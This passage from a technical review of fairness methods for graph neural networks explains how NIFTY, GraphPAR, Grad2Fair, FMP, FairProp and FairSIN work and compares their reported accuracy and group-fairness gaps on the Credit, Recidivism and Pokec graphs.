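| | Infomax | 68.0 → 72.0 | 16.2 → 1.0 | 36.8 → 9.3 |
| | JK | 71.5 → 70.4 | 9.1 → 0.1 | 20.1 → 5.0 |
| Recidivism | GCN | 86.5 → 81.4 | 9.0 → 0.8 | 8.5 → 3.2 |
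| | GIN | 81.3 → 84.3 | 12.4 → 1.1 | 9.9 → 6.6 |
| | GraphSAGE | 91.3 → 92.4 | 6.4 → 0.5 | 1.8 → 6.4 |
| | Infomax | 89.2 → 79.7 | 6.3 → 0.6 | 7.4 → 4.0 |
| | JK | 88.6 → 81.7 | 4.2 → 0.6 | 7.6 → 4.3 |
| Credit | GCN | 73.0 → 71.9 | 2.0 → 0.6 | 10.8 → 12.4 |
| | GIN | 73.7 → 71.3 | 14.9 → 0.6 | 13.5 → 4.9 |
| | GraphSAGE | 75.2 → 73.3 | 12.0 → 0.4 | 15.7 → 12.7 |
| | Infomax | 74.2 → 71.9 | 4.9 → 0.1 | 14.6 → 11.8 |
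| | JK | 73.8 → 72.1 | 6.0 → 0.0 | 12.7 → 11.8 |

The flip rate, which NIFTY is designed to reduce, fell in all 15 combinations. ΔSP fell in 13, but often by much less. With JK on Credit, flips almost disappeared while ΔSP fell by less than a point. In the other two combinations, ΔSP rose. It more than tripled with GraphSAGE on Recidivism, well outside the variation between runs, but the increase with GCN on Credit could be noise. AUC fell in 12 combinations, by almost ten points with Infomax on Recidivism, although Agarwal and colleagues say that NIFTY does not sacrifice predictive performance.

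FairGNN's two backbones both average over neighbours, but Dai and Wang tuned the loss weights separately for each, using α = 100 and β = 1 for GCN and α = 2 and β = 0.1 for GAT. Anyone who switches backbones should therefore expect to retune FairGNN, and new graphs may require retuning too. When Agarwal and colleagues ran FairGNN with a GCN, following Dai and Wang's guidelines, ΔSP was only slightly lower than for a plain GCN on German and Recidivism, and on Credit it was higher, at 15.9 points compared with 10.8.

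Both methods require more computation during training. FairGNN runs a second GNN, the estimator, alongside the classifier, and NIFTY computes representations for the altered nodes as well as the originals. NIFTY also needs every node's sensitive attribute, because it flips that attribute.

### Adapting a frozen model: GraphPAR

FairGNN and NIFTY train the whole network for one task and one sensitive attribute. This is wasteful for a pre-trained graph model, which learns general representations once, without task labels, and then serves many tasks. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Endowing Pre-trained Graph Models with Provable Fairness*, developed GraphPAR, which freezes such a model and trains only an adapter, a small network between the model's representations and the classifier. It works in three steps:

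1. Average the frozen representations of each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, a, in which the groups differ.
2. Make copies of each person's representation by adding between −0.5 and 0.5 times a (by default, 20 copies).
3. Train the adapter so that the copies lead to the same prediction.

Zhang and colleagues tried two versions of the third step. RandAT trains the adapter and classifier to predict the person's true label from every copy. MinMax finds the copy whose adapted representation is furthest from the original's and reduces that distance, while also training on the label.

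The default range is just wide enough for copies of the two groups' average members to meet at the midpoint between them. Moving along a also changes correlated features, which NIFTY's flip does not change. In the lender example, a woman's copies would differ in job tenure as well as gender, so the penalty would now apply to the five-year rule.

The table averages results over three pre-trained models. Each cell gives accuracy, then ΔSP.

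| Graph | No adapter | RandAT | MinMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 73.6 / 8.1 | 74.1 / 5.9 | 72.2 / 4.6 |
| Pokec-z | 67.6 / 6.1 | 66.9 / 2.7 | 67.5 / 1.8 |
| Pokec-n | 68.3 / 3.0 | 68.5 / 1.8 | 68.5 / 1.5 |
| Income | 73.6 / 24.8 | 74.0 / 18.6 | 73.3 / 10.1 |

Both versions reduced ΔSP for every model on every graph, and MinMax never lowered accuracy by more than about 1.5 points. The three models were pre-trained with different methods, but all used a GCN, so the results do not show transfer across architectures.

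GraphPAR can also certify individual predictions. It adds random noise to the inputs of the adapter and the classifier to calculate how far the adapter's output can move as a representation shifts along a, and how far it would have to move to change the prediction. If the first distance is smaller, the prediction is stable across the whole range of shifts with high confidence. MinMax achieved this for 78–96% of nodes, compared with 0–28% without an adapter. The certificate covers movement in only one direction and, like NIFTY's flip rate, does not limit ΔSP.

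GraphPAR tunes 91% fewer parameters than the pre-trained model contains. The frozen model computes its representations only once, so training the adapter involves no further message passing. But GraphPAR still needs group labels to find *a*, and each new sensitive attribute requires a new adapter.

### Training without group labels: Grad2Fair

*Grad2Fair* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works without using or estimating group labels. It relies on gradients, which measure how sharply a node's error changes as its features change. On seven artificial graphs, the difference between the groups' average gradients among misclassified nodes had a correlation of 0.93 with ΔSP. The pattern is less dependable on real data, where the two groups' gradients barely overlapped on German but overlapped completely on Pokec-z.

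Grad2Fair therefore begins by making a network more biased. After 50 or 100 ordinary epochs, it continues training only on the half of the training nodes with the most confident predictions. The assumption is that these nodes fit shortcuts that work for the majority, and that the nodes the network then misclassifies belong disproportionately to the minority.

A second network then trains on all the training nodes, with more weight on those the first network misclassified. For each misclassified node, Grad2Fair computes the length of the gradient and rescales it to a value k between 0 and 1. The node's weight is 1 + λk. Correctly classified nodes keep a weight of 1. If three misclassified applicants have gradient lengths of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, their k values are 0, 0.5 and 1, so with λ = 10 their weights are 1, 6 and 11.

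| Graph and backbone | Plain accuracy / ΔSP | Grad2Fair accuracy / ΔSP |
|---|---|---|
| Credit, GCN | 73.8 / 11.9 | 75.0 / 4.7 |
| Credit, GIN | 74.6 / 11.3 | 74.8 / 4.9 |
| Pokec-n, GCN | 68.6 / 2.8 | 67.2 / 0.9 |
| Pokec-z, GIN | 68.3 / 3.6 | 66.7 / 1.6 |

The improvement was largest on Credit, but the standard deviation of ΔSP with GCN was 4.6 points, almost as large as the average. Always predicting the majority class would also be more accurate on Credit, at 77.9%. On Recidivism, Zhu and colleagues report a significant drop in F1 with GIN, possibly because confident and unconfident nodes have similar surroundings in that graph.

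The amplification stage has weak support, since removing it improved fairness in most cases, and Zhu and colleagues left it out of their reported results for Credit and Pokec-n. Removing the weighting, however, returned the gap to roughly that of a plain network. Weighting all nodes by their gradients, rather than only the misclassified ones, gave no consistent benefit and sometimes widened the gap.

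Grad2Fair takes little computation. With GCN on the Credit dataset, an epoch took 0.063 seconds, about the same as for the plain network. Fairwos, which infers artificial group labels, took 0.44 seconds. Grad2Fair trains two networks, but Zhu and colleagues found that its total training time was usually shorter than a plain network's because it needed fewer epochs.

Choosing the settings is harder, because a lender who wanted the combination with the smallest ΔSP would need the missing group labels. The search covered 1,040 combinations (20 values of λ, 13 lengths for the first stage, two for the second and two learning rates). Zhu and colleagues propose a substitute for ΔSP, GradDist, which measures the distance between the two highest peaks in the distribution of gradients. On artificial graphs, its correlation with the level of bias was 0.87 to 0.90. In real data, however, the two peaks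 could reflect a division by region when the lender is worried about gender.

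## Changing how the network passes messages: FMP and FairProp

Fair message passing (FMP) and FairProp, which both build on the APPNP backbone, correct the representations during message passing, so the network can train on the ordinary classification loss. FairGNN, NIFTY and Grad2Fair instead change what the network learns and leave message passing unchanged.

### Message passing as smoothing

Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Predict then Propagate*, designed APPNP to draw on distant neighbours. Once an ordinary network has scored each node for each class from its features alone, the scores spread by repeating one step, with no further weights to learn:

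new H = (1 − γ)SH + γH⁰

H⁰ holds the original scores, S is the table of edges rescaled as in a GCN, and γ is the share taken from the original scores at every step. That share lets APPNP run many steps without the nodes' scores becoming alike, as they do in a GCN with many layers. On four academic graphs, with 100 runs on each, APPNP was 0.3 to 1.7 points more accurate than a GCN.

The same step also follows from an optimisation problem. Suppose one wants scores that stay close to the originals but vary little between linked nodes. With d for a node's number of neighbours, that means minimising

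½γ ‖H − H⁰‖² + ½(1 − γ) Σ ‖h_u/√(d_u + 1) − h_v/√(d_v + 1)‖²

where the sum runs over all edges. The gradient, the direction in which this total rises fastest, is H − (1 − γ)SH − γH⁰. Subtracting it from H leaves (1 − γ)SH + γH⁰, which is exactly APPNP's step. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View on Graph Neural Networks as Graph Signal Denoising*, prove this and extend it to other designs. A GCN layer takes a single step on a similar problem and then starts a new one with new weights, while GAT roughly corresponds to a version where the strength of smoothing varies between nodes.

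If message passing is a way to minimize an objective, one can add a fairness requirement to that objective and derive new message-passing steps from the result.

### The fairness term in FMP

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness in Graphs*, add the following penalty to the smoothing objective:

λ × Σ over classes |average predicted probability in group 0 − average predicted probability in group 1|

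For a yes-or-no decision, the sum is twice the difference between the groups' average probabilities of approval. Each layer of FMP has five steps:

1. Take an ordinary APPNP step.
2. Provisionally correct the scores using u, which records for each class how hard to push the groups and in which direction.
3. Measure the gap that remains between the groups' average probabilities and add a multiple of it to u.
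4. Cap each entry of u at λ in either direction.
5. Return to the result of step 1 and correct it with the new u.

FMP's correction pushes the two groups in opposite directions. Its size is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is a person's approval probability. This is 0.25 when p is 50% but about 0.05 when p is 95%, so FMP mostly moves borderline cases.

FMP's penalty is computed on probabilities, which makes the objective non-convex. In a convex problem, a point halfway between two solutions is never worse than the worse of the two, and small downhill steps lead to the best solution. Under FMP's penalty, the halfway point can be worse than both. Suppose group A has two people and group B has one, and each person's score is their approval score minus their rejection score. With scores of 4 and −4 in A and 0 in B, both groups have an average approval probability of 50%. With scores of 2 for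 everyone, both have 88%. Halfway between these two fair solutions, the scores are 3 and −1 in A and 1 in B, which gives 61% for A and 73% for B.

Kariotakis and Konar object that FMP may therefore never reach the optimum, and that its balance between accuracy and fairness depends on delicate tuning. Jiang and colleagues' own experiments support the second point. In their search over 77 combinations of settings, accuracy and ΔSP were extremely sensitive to the strength of smoothing.

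Their main results are averages over five runs. The sensitive attribute is region on the Pokec graphs and nationality on NBA. Each cell shows accuracy, then ΔSP.

| Graph | Network without edges | GCN | APPNP | FMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 70.5 / 1.6 | 71.8 / 3.3 | 66.9 / 3.9 | 70.5 / 0.8 |
| Pokec-n | 72.5 / 1.5 | 73.1 / 3.5 | 69.8 / 2.0 | 72.2 / 0.7 |
| NBA | 65.6 / 22.4 | 61.9 / 23.7 | 63.8 / 26.5 | 73.3 / 18.9 |

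FMP is APPNP plus a correction, yet it was two to ten points more accurate than APPNP, so tuning probably explains part of its advantage. Jiang and colleagues included zero in the smoothing strengths they searched, and at zero FMP ignores the edges. On both Pokec graphs, FMP's accuracy is within 0.4 points of the network without edges, so its small fairness gaps may be partly due to weaker message passing as well as the correction.

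*Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* proposed GMMD in 2023, which, like FMP, builds the sensitive attribute into aggregation, although Kariotakis and Konar describe FMP as the only earlier method to do so. GMMD penalises differences between the groups' whole distributions. At each step, a node adds a little of the representation of every node in the other group and subtracts a little of every node in its own, with similar nodes counting most. The full method needs a weight for every pair of nodes, or 4.6 billion on Pokec-z, though the paper also derives a variant that needs less computation.

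### FairProp's projection

In October 2026, Kariotakis and Konar replaced FMP's penalty with a constraint that every group's scores have the same average. This constraint is convex because a set of scores halfway between two sets that satisfy it also satisfies it. Each layer of their method, FairProp, takes an APPNP step and then a projection, which moves the scores to the nearest set that satisfies the constraint.

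"Nearest" means the smallest sum of squared changes. The cheapest way to change a group's mean by a given amount is to shift every member by that amount, since uneven shifts add to the sum of squares. If groups A and B are to meet at a common mean m, the total cost is

n_A (m − mean of A)² + n_B (m − mean of B)²

where n_A and n_B are the sizes of the groups. The cost is lowest when m is the mean of all nodes, so

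new h_v = h_v − mean of v's group + overall mean

The formula works for any number of groups and has no settings to tune. Here it is for four people, again using the approval score minus the rejection score, so that the network approves anyone above zero:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores after the APPNP step | 3 and 1 | −3 and −9 |
| Group mean | 2 | −6 |
| After subtracting the group mean | 1 and −1 | 3 and −3 |
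| After adding the overall mean of −2 | −1 and −3 | 1 and −5 |

Both groups now average −2.

### Equal averages and unequal approvals

Before the projection, the network approves both people in A and nobody in B, a ΔSP of 100 points. Afterwards, it approves nobody in A and one person in B, so ΔSP is still 50 points, now in B's favour. The two groups' average scores now match, but B's scores are more spread out and one of them crosses the cut-off.

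Kariotakis and Konar prove a bound on the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. One part of the bound grows with the distance between the group means, and the other grows with the spread within groups. The projection removes only the first part. If each of the two class scores has a standard deviation of 1 within a group, the second part alone allows a difference of 100 percentage points, so the bound guarantees nothing. Like FairGNN's covariance term, the bound concerns average probabilities, not approvals.

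To reduce the spread, FairProp can add a penalty that pulls each node towards its group's mean. In tests on link prediction, the gap reached zero only at penalties so strong that AUC collapsed, because penalties that strong make all nodes' representations nearly the same. The results below use the projection alone.

Equal averages are enough when the network predicts a quantity and the goal is equal average predictions. In Kariotakis and Konar's regression tests, FairProp reduced the gap between the groups' average predictions to exactly zero on all three graphs. The error in predicting profile completeness hardly changed on the Pokec graphs, but the average error in predicting credit scores on German rose by 19%, from 0.404 to 0.481. EDITS reduced the gap on German from APPNP's 0.089 to 0.024, with an error of only 0.414.

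### Why the projection runs after every step

Every APPNP step mixes in the original scores, whose group means differ, so later steps would undo an early projection. A single projection after the final step would equalise the means, but it would shift all members of a group by the same amount, regardless of their position in the graph. Projecting after every step moves the scores towards those that best satisfy the smoothing objective among scores with equal group means.

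Suppose the four people form a chain in the order of the table, so that the middle two each have a contact in the other group, and APPNP produces their scores of 3, 1, −3 and −9 after many steps. A single projection at the end moves everyone by 4. With γ = 0.1, FairProp's repeated projections move the two people at the ends by 4.8 and the middle two by 3.2, giving −1.8 and −2.2 in A and 0.2 and −4.2 in B. The middle two move less because the corrections spread along the edges, and A's downward corrections partly cancel B's upward ones where the groups meet. The scores within each group also end up closer together, but ΔSP is still 50 points.

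Kariotakis and Konar also argue that a single projection treats small groups unfairly, because the smaller group has to move further. In Credit, the smaller age group is 9% of the graph, so its members would move 91% of the distance between the group means. Repeated projection does not necessarily solve this. Single and repeated projection would give identical results if no edges joined the groups and every node had the same number of neighbours. Credit comes close to the first condition, since about 95% of its edges stay within an age group. Kariotakis and Konar illustrate the difference on a simulated graph of 280 nodes, but they report no accuracy or ΔSP for a single projection on the real graphs.

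FairProp provably converges to the best fair solution, and each step removes at least a fraction γ of the remaining distance. The tests used ten steps, mostly with γ = 0.1, which could leave up to 35% of the initial distance. The group means are exactly equal after any number of steps.

### FairProp against other methods

Kariotakis and Konar compared FairProp with 18 other fairness methods on node classification, link prediction and node regression, averaging results over 20 runs. For the other methods, they used the published code and settings where available. The node classification tests include 14 of the 18 and use age as the sensitive attribute in Credit, race in Recidivism and gender in the Pokec graphs. Each cell gives accuracy, then ΔSP, and a dash means the method ran out of memory or took too long.

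| Method | Approach | Credit | Recidivism | Pokec-z | Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | No fairness intervention | 80.9 / 3.5 | 67.1 / 18.4 | 67.6 / 5.2 | 67.7 / 6.6 |
| FairProp | Projection after every step | 80.8 / 0.4 | 66.8 / 3.5 | 67.2 / 0.7 | 67.3 / 0.2 |
| FMP | Penalty within message passing | 81.2 / 3.5 | 69.8 / 19.1 | 65.8 / 3.9 | 65.3 / 1.7 |
| EDITS | Learned edits to features and edges | – | 65.8 / 19.1 | – | – |
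| FairEdit | Greedy edits to the graph | – | 68.1 / 19.2 | – | – |
| FairGNN | Adversary and covariance penalty | 79.9 / 2.9 | 54.0 / 10.8 | 53.9 / 5.0 | 52.8 / 4.4 |
| NIFTY | Flipped sensitive attribute | 80.2 / 10.1 | 68.1 / 19.8 | 65.5 / 11.5 | 64.7 / 4.7 |
| FairVGNN | Adversarial masking of features | 80.0 / 0.8 | 65.5 / 19.5 | – | – |
| FairGAT | Less attention to edges that add to the gap | 79.4 / 1.2 | 67.8 / 15.1 | 69.4 / 2.0 | 68.6 / 2.3 |
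| RawlsGCN | Edges rescaled by number of neighbours, ignoring groups | 79.6 / 1.7 | 67.9 / 18.7 | 57.1 / 2.5 | 54.5 / 2.6 |
| FairWalk | Random walks rebalanced between groups | 73.4 / 1.5 | 60.8 / 14.0 | 63.1 / 4.3 | 61.6 / 4.4 |
| CrossWalk | Random walks rebalanced between groups | 73.6 / 3.1 | 60.6 / 16.1 | 63.1 / 5.2 | 62.3 / 4.9 |
| FairINV | Groups inferred during training | 79.2 / 7.2 | 67.3 / 21.1 | 63.1 / 8.0 | 62.4 / 5.6 |
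| FairSAD | Group information kept in a separate part of the representation | 78.1 / 0.4 | 63.4 / 10.0 | – | – |
| DAB-GNN | Separate representations for different sources of bias | 79.6 / 4.6 | 63.3 / 8.7 | 66.5 / 3.9 | 65.1 / 4.6 |
| FairGP | Graph transformer on a partitioned graph | 81.6 / 3.3 | 68.0 / 6.4 | – | – |

The comparison with APPNP is the most informative because FairProp differs from it only in the projection. FairProp's ΔSP was 81% to 97% lower than APPNP's, and its accuracy was at most 0.4 points lower, which is less than the variation between runs on the Pokec graphs. On Credit, a majority-class predictor would reach 77.9% accuracy. FairProp is about three points above that, while FairSAD, with the same ΔSP, reaches only 78.1%.

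Recidivism has the largest remaining gap, 3.5 points, even though the projection makes the group means exactly equal. APPNP was already wrong about a third of the people in that graph, so Zhao and Gordon's inequality allowed a much smaller gap without more errors. These figures are not comparable with other results for Recidivism because Kariotakis and Konar's graph has 6,172 nodes, while the version used elsewhere has 18,876. A plain GCN was 86% accurate on Recidivism in the BeMap tests, but no method in this table reaches 70%, so the two graphs probably come from different data.

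FairProp has the lowest ΔSP on every graph, tied with FairSAD on Credit, but some methods are more accurate. FairGAT is 2.2 points more accurate on Pokec-z and 1.3 on Pokec-n, with gaps of about two points. Someone who can accept gaps of that size might reasonably prefer FairGAT.

The other methods may also do better with different settings. FMP has about the same ΔSP as APPNP on Credit and Recidivism, but the table shows only one of its possible trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, and a larger penalty might lower its ΔSP. FairGNN's accuracy on the Pokec graphs is 16 to 17 points below what Dai and Wang reported, which suggests that training failed. Dai and Wang used region as the sensitive attribute, but that alone would hardly explain such a large drop.

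EDITS and FairEdit finished running only on Recidivism, where their gaps were slightly larger than APPNP's. On Credit, EDITS needs about 10.8 GB of memory, more than the 8 GB on the graphics card Kariotakis and Konar used.

FairDrop appears only in the link prediction tests, on three citation networks. The articles are split into two arbitrary groups, according to whether their topic has an odd or an even number in the dataset. The gap is again between same-group and different-group pairs, here the difference in their average predicted link probability. Each cell gives AUC in percent, then the gap in points.

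| Method | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | 90.8 / 3.1 | 88.5 / 1.4 | 95.7 / 8.1 |
| FairProp | 89.7 / 0.3 | 87.5 / 0.2 | 94.2 / 0.3 |
| FairDrop | 92.2 / 2.2 | 90.0 / 1.5 | 96.7 / 6.0 |
| EDITS | 90.5 / 0.9 | 87.9 / 0.8 | 96.6 / 2.8 |
| FairEdit | 79.9 / 1.5 | 80.8 / 1.2 | 91.4 / 0.4 |
| FairAdj | 91.5 / 1.9 | 88.8 / 1.3 | 96.9 / 5.0 |
| FairGNN | 68.3 / 0.8 | 80.8 / 1.9 | 87.3 / 0.7 |

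FairDrop has a higher AUC than FairProp on all three networks, but its gap is 7 to 20 times as large. EDITS also has a higher AUC, and its gaps of one to three points are closer to FairProp's.

### Added computation and group data

Each projection takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features, which in node classification are just the two class scores. On Pokec-z, spreading one score takes about 1.3 million multiplications, because each of the 617,958 edges carries a message in both directions and every node also keeps part of its own score. The projection makes two passes over the 67,796 nodes, one to compute the means and one to shift the scores, which adds roughly a tenth to that work. On Credit, where nodes have fewer edges, it adds about a fifth.

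FMP's correction also takes time proportional to nodes times classes. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, FMP took 15% longer than a network that uses no edges on Pokec-z and 47% longer on Pokec-n. Adding an adversary to a GCN increased its running time by 89%, while adding a fairness penalty to the loss increased it by 6%. FairProp also takes less time to tune because exact projection has no fairness weight. Its optional tolerance, which lets the group means differ slightly, had little effect on node classification accuracy.

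Both methods require everyone's group membership when making predictions, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A lender that does not know an applicant's group cannot tell which mean to subtract. If the lender does know, using the group in the decision raises the same legal problem as PostProcess. New applicants also change the group means, and therefore other people's scores, unless the lender keeps using the old means.

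Jiang and colleagues see the explicit use of the sensitive attribute as an advantage because an auditor can measure its effect by comparing a person's scores before and after the correction. With an adversary or a penalty in the loss, the effect is hidden in the trained weights, and the auditor would have to train a second network to measure it.

### Dependence on APPNP

Kariotakis and Konar tested FairProp only on APPNP and left other designs derived from optimisation problems to future work. One could insert the projection after each layer of a GCN, but the next layer's nonlinear function could separate the means again, and the convergence proof would not apply. GMMD is more flexible in principle, since its designers describe how to build it into GAT and GIN.

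An organisation that already uses another backbone would have to switch to APPNP, and the switch could reduce accuracy more than the projection does. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, APPNP was 4.9 points less accurate than a GCN on Pokec-z and 3.3 points less accurate on Pokec-n.

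## One method applied to the data and to the model: FairSIN

EDITS and PFR-AX correct the data before training, while FMP and FairProp correct the scores inside the network. These methods differ in so many other ways that we can learn little from comparing them about where it is better to intervene. *FairSIN* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies one idea to both the data and the model and tests the versions on the same graphs and backbones, which is closer to a controlled comparison.

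### Adding information instead of deleting it

Yang and colleagues argue that dropping edges or masking features discards information about the task as well as the group. FairSIN instead adds information from each node's neighbours in the other group, to offset the signal of the node's own group.

Suppose an applicant in group A has a feature value of 0.6. Their four contacts in A also have 0.6, and their one contact in group B has 0.4. An applicant in B has a value of 0.4, four contacts in B with 0.4 and one in A with 0.6. FairSIN can either multiply the weight of cross-group edges by 1 + δ or add δ times the average value of an applicant's contacts in the other group to the applicant's own value.

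| | Applicant in A | Applicant in B |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' average, unedited | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Neighbours' average, cross-group edges reweighted with δ = 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Own value, unedited | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Own value after the addition, δ = 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Own value after the addition, δ = 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Own value after the addition, δ = 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

In general, the addition multiplies the difference between the groups by 1 − δ. The difference is zero at δ = 1 and reverses sign when δ is greater than 1.

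Reweighting keeps more information than FairDrop. In the earlier example with 16 neighbours, either method can balance the two groups. FairDrop then leaves 5.1 neighbours on average, while the reweighted average has as little scatter as a plain average over 10.2 neighbours. A guess at the label would be right 68% of the time after reweighting, compared with 63% after FairDrop.

### People with no neighbours in the other group

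On Pokec-n, 46,134 of 66,569 people (69%) have no friends in the other region, and on Pokec-z the share is 63%. Reweighting has no effect on these people's immediate neighbourhoods, and it is too weak for many of the others. The average person on Pokec-z has 0.9 friends in the other region and 18.3 in their own, so balancing them would take a δ of about 19. Yang and colleagues tried values only up to 10. In Recidivism, by contrast, only 32 of the 18,876 defendants lack a neighbour in the other group.

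To make the addition possible for everyone, Yang and colleagues train a small network, the estimator, to predict the average features of a person's other-group neighbours from the person's own features. The estimator learns from people who have such neighbours and produces an estimate for every person. Someone in region A with no friends in region B receives values typical of the B friends of similar people.

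The estimator can offset group membership only to the extent that the features predict it. In the averaging example, a single value predicts a person's group correctly only 60% of the time. The best estimate for everybody is therefore close to 0.5, midway between the two groups' means, and at δ = 1 the addition removes about 6% of the difference between the groups instead of all of it. The correction works much better if the features together predict the group well or include it.

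### What each version computes

- FairSIN-G reweights the cross-group edges before training. It needs one multiplication per edge and no learning, but it has to know the group at both ends of every edge.
- FairSIN-F trains the estimator before the classifier, adds δ times the estimates to everyone's features and saves the result. It can process a new applicant without knowing their group, unless the group is one of the features.
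- The full FairSIN repeats the addition at every layer of the GNN, with a separate estimator for each layer, and trains the estimators alongside the GNN. It also has a discriminator, which is an adversary like FairGNN's.

Training the full version alternates between three updates:

1. Adjust the estimators to predict other-group neighbours more accurately and to increase the discriminator's error.
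2. Adjust the GNN to reduce its classification error and to increase the discriminator's error.
3. Adjust the discriminator to reduce its own error.

The estimators are not trained on the classification error, so even in the full version the added features are not tailored to the task. The full version corrects every layer because message passing restores some of the bias. When Yang and colleagues trained a network to predict people's groups, it was less accurate with the corrected features than with the originals, but its accuracy rose again once the corrected features had passed along the edges.

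FairSIN-G and FairSIN-F each produce a dataset that any GNN can use for any task. The full version also runs with any backbone, but each new network needs its own training run.

### Accuracy and gaps by version

Each cell gives accuracy, ΔSP and ΔEO, averaged over five runs.

| Backbone and graph | Untreated | FairSIN-G | FairSIN-F | Full FairSIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Recidivism | 87.6 / 6.9 / 5.3 | 85.6 / 6.6 / 5.6 | 87.6 / 5.5 / 3.5 | 87.7 / 4.6 / 2.8 |
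| GCN, Pokec-n | 68.6 / 3.8 / 2.9 | 68.2 / 2.6 / 1.7 | 68.0 / 1.2 / 1.0 | 69.3 / 0.6 / 0.4 |
| GCN, Pokec-z | 66.8 / 4.0 / 2.8 | 65.7 / 3.5 / 2.4 | 66.4 / 2.5 / 2.0 | 67.8 / 1.5 / 0.6 |
| GIN, Recidivism | 83.5 / 7.6 / 6.2 | 86.1 / 6.9 / 6.8 | 86.5 / 6.0 / 6.0 | 86.5 / 4.4 / 4.2 |
| GIN, Pokec-n | 69.3 / 3.7 / 2.6 | 67.7 / 2.0 / 1.5 | 68.9 / 1.5 / 0.8 | 69.6 / 1.1 / 1.0 |
| GIN, Pokec-z | 65.8 / 2.0 / 2.2 | 65.1 / 1.6 / 1.7 | 66.0 / 1.5 / 1.1 | 66.7 / 0.6 / 1.0 |
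| GraphSAGE, Recidivism | 88.1 / 1.1 / 2.6 | 88.8 / 4.0 / 1.7 | 88.5 / 0.7 / 1.9 | 88.7 / 0.6 / 1.5 |
| GraphSAGE, Pokec-n | 69.0 / 3.1 / 2.2 | 69.1 / 2.0 / 1.7 | 69.3 / 1.8 / 1.6 | 69.1 / 1.0 / 1.0 |
| GraphSAGE, Pokec-z | 66.6 / 4.7 / 2.7 | 66.2 / 5.0 / 2.9 | 67.0 / 3.3 / 1.9 | 68.0 / 1.7 / 0.7 |

FairSIN-F narrowed both gaps in all nine combinations and never lowered accuracy by more than 0.6 points. The full version also narrowed them and was slightly more accurate than the untreated network every time. FairSIN-G was less reliable. With GraphSAGE on Recidivism, it more than tripled ΔSP, perhaps because 46% of neighbours in that graph already come from the other group. A δ of 0.16 is enough to balance the two groups, and a much larger δ gives the other group too much weight.

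The next table shows how much of the full version's reduction in each gap the two data-only versions achieve.

| Backbone and graph | FairSIN-G, ΔSP | FairSIN-F, ΔSP | FairSIN-G, ΔEO | FairSIN-F, ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Recidivism | 12% | 57% | gap widens | 72% |
| GCN, Pokec-n | 37% | 81% | 50% | 78% |
| GCN, Pokec-z | 17% | 58% | 16% | 34% |
| GIN, Recidivism | 19% | 50% | gap widens | 10% |
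| GIN, Pokec-n | 67% | 85% | 66% | 109% |
| GIN, Pokec-z | 32% | 39% | 37% | 89% |
| GraphSAGE, Recidivism | gap widens | 84% | 81% | 68% |
| GraphSAGE, Pokec-n | 53% | 63% | 47% | 50% |
| GraphSAGE, Pokec-z | gap widens | 49% | gap widens | 41% |

Over all nine combinations, FairSIN-F achieves 62% of the total reduction in ΔSP and 59% of the reduction in ΔEO, while FairSIN-G achieves only 13% and 21%. Individual percentages are rough because many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. With GraphSAGE on Recidivism, for example, the full version reduces ΔSP by only half a point.

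Yang and colleagues timed only the full version of FairSIN, so it is unclear how much time the data-only versions save. With a GCN on Recidivism and Credit, the full version trained faster than FairGNN, NIFTY, EDITS and FairVGNN, but in Sasaki's separate benchmark, FairSIN took longer than the other model-side methods. FairSIN-F should need less computation, as Yang and colleagues say, because its estimator trains without message passing. It also needs little memory, since the new features for Pokec-z take up about 75 MB, a tiny fraction of what EDITS needs.

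### The discriminator's share of the gain

The full version moves FairSIN-F's correction into the network and adds a discriminator. Yang and colleagues also tested each change alone. The averages below cover all nine combinations.

| | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 73.9 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Discriminator only | 73.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Correction at every layer, no discriminator | 74.4 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
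| Both (full FairSIN) | 74.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| FairSIN-F, for comparison | 74.2 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Moving the correction into the network had almost no benefit by itself. Without the discriminator, the in-network version had a higher ΔSP than FairSIN-F in seven of nine combinations, though most of the differences were small. The full version's advantage over FairSIN-F therefore seems to come mainly from the discriminator.

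The discriminator alone lowers average ΔSP by 0.9 points and the correction alone by 1.2, which together nearly equal the 2.3-point reduction from using both. Both are changes to the model, however, and Yang and colleagues did not test FairSIN-F with a discriminator. If the discriminator lowered FairSIN-F's average by another 0.9 points, the result would match the full version's, and a lender could keep one corrected dataset and add a discriminator only where needed.

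The full version also has more parameters and more settings to search, because it has an estimator for every layer and can use a different δ in each. A larger search is more likely to find a small gap by luck, which matters more when only a few tenths of a point separate the versions. And if Yang and colleagues tuned δ separately for each backbone, FairSIN-F's results show that the method works on all three, but not that a single saved dataset would work on all three.

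The rule for stopping training may also matter. According to Sasaki, FairSIN's original code considers both fairness and accuracy when deciding when to stop. When Sasaki stopped training at the best accuracy instead, FairSIN with a GCN had a larger ΔSP than a plain GCN on both Recidivism (9.4 points against 8.3) and Credit (4.9 against 3.8). In the experiments in *FairGP* (2024), which proposes a fair graph transformer, FairSIN instead cut a GCN's ΔSP on Credit from 12.9 points to 1.9. But FairSIN's accuracy there was 78.1%, almost the same as a majority-class predictor's, so that result may mean little.

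### Fair-ICD and other combinations

*Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (Wo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents Fair-ICD, which combines an altered graph with an adversary. Fair-ICD keeps every cross-group edge. For an edge within a group, it looks among the neighbour's closest matches on features for someone from the other group to replace the neighbour. On Pokec-n, this raises the average number of other-group neighbours from 0.7 to 8.1 out of 16.5 and cuts the share of people with none from 69% to 12%.

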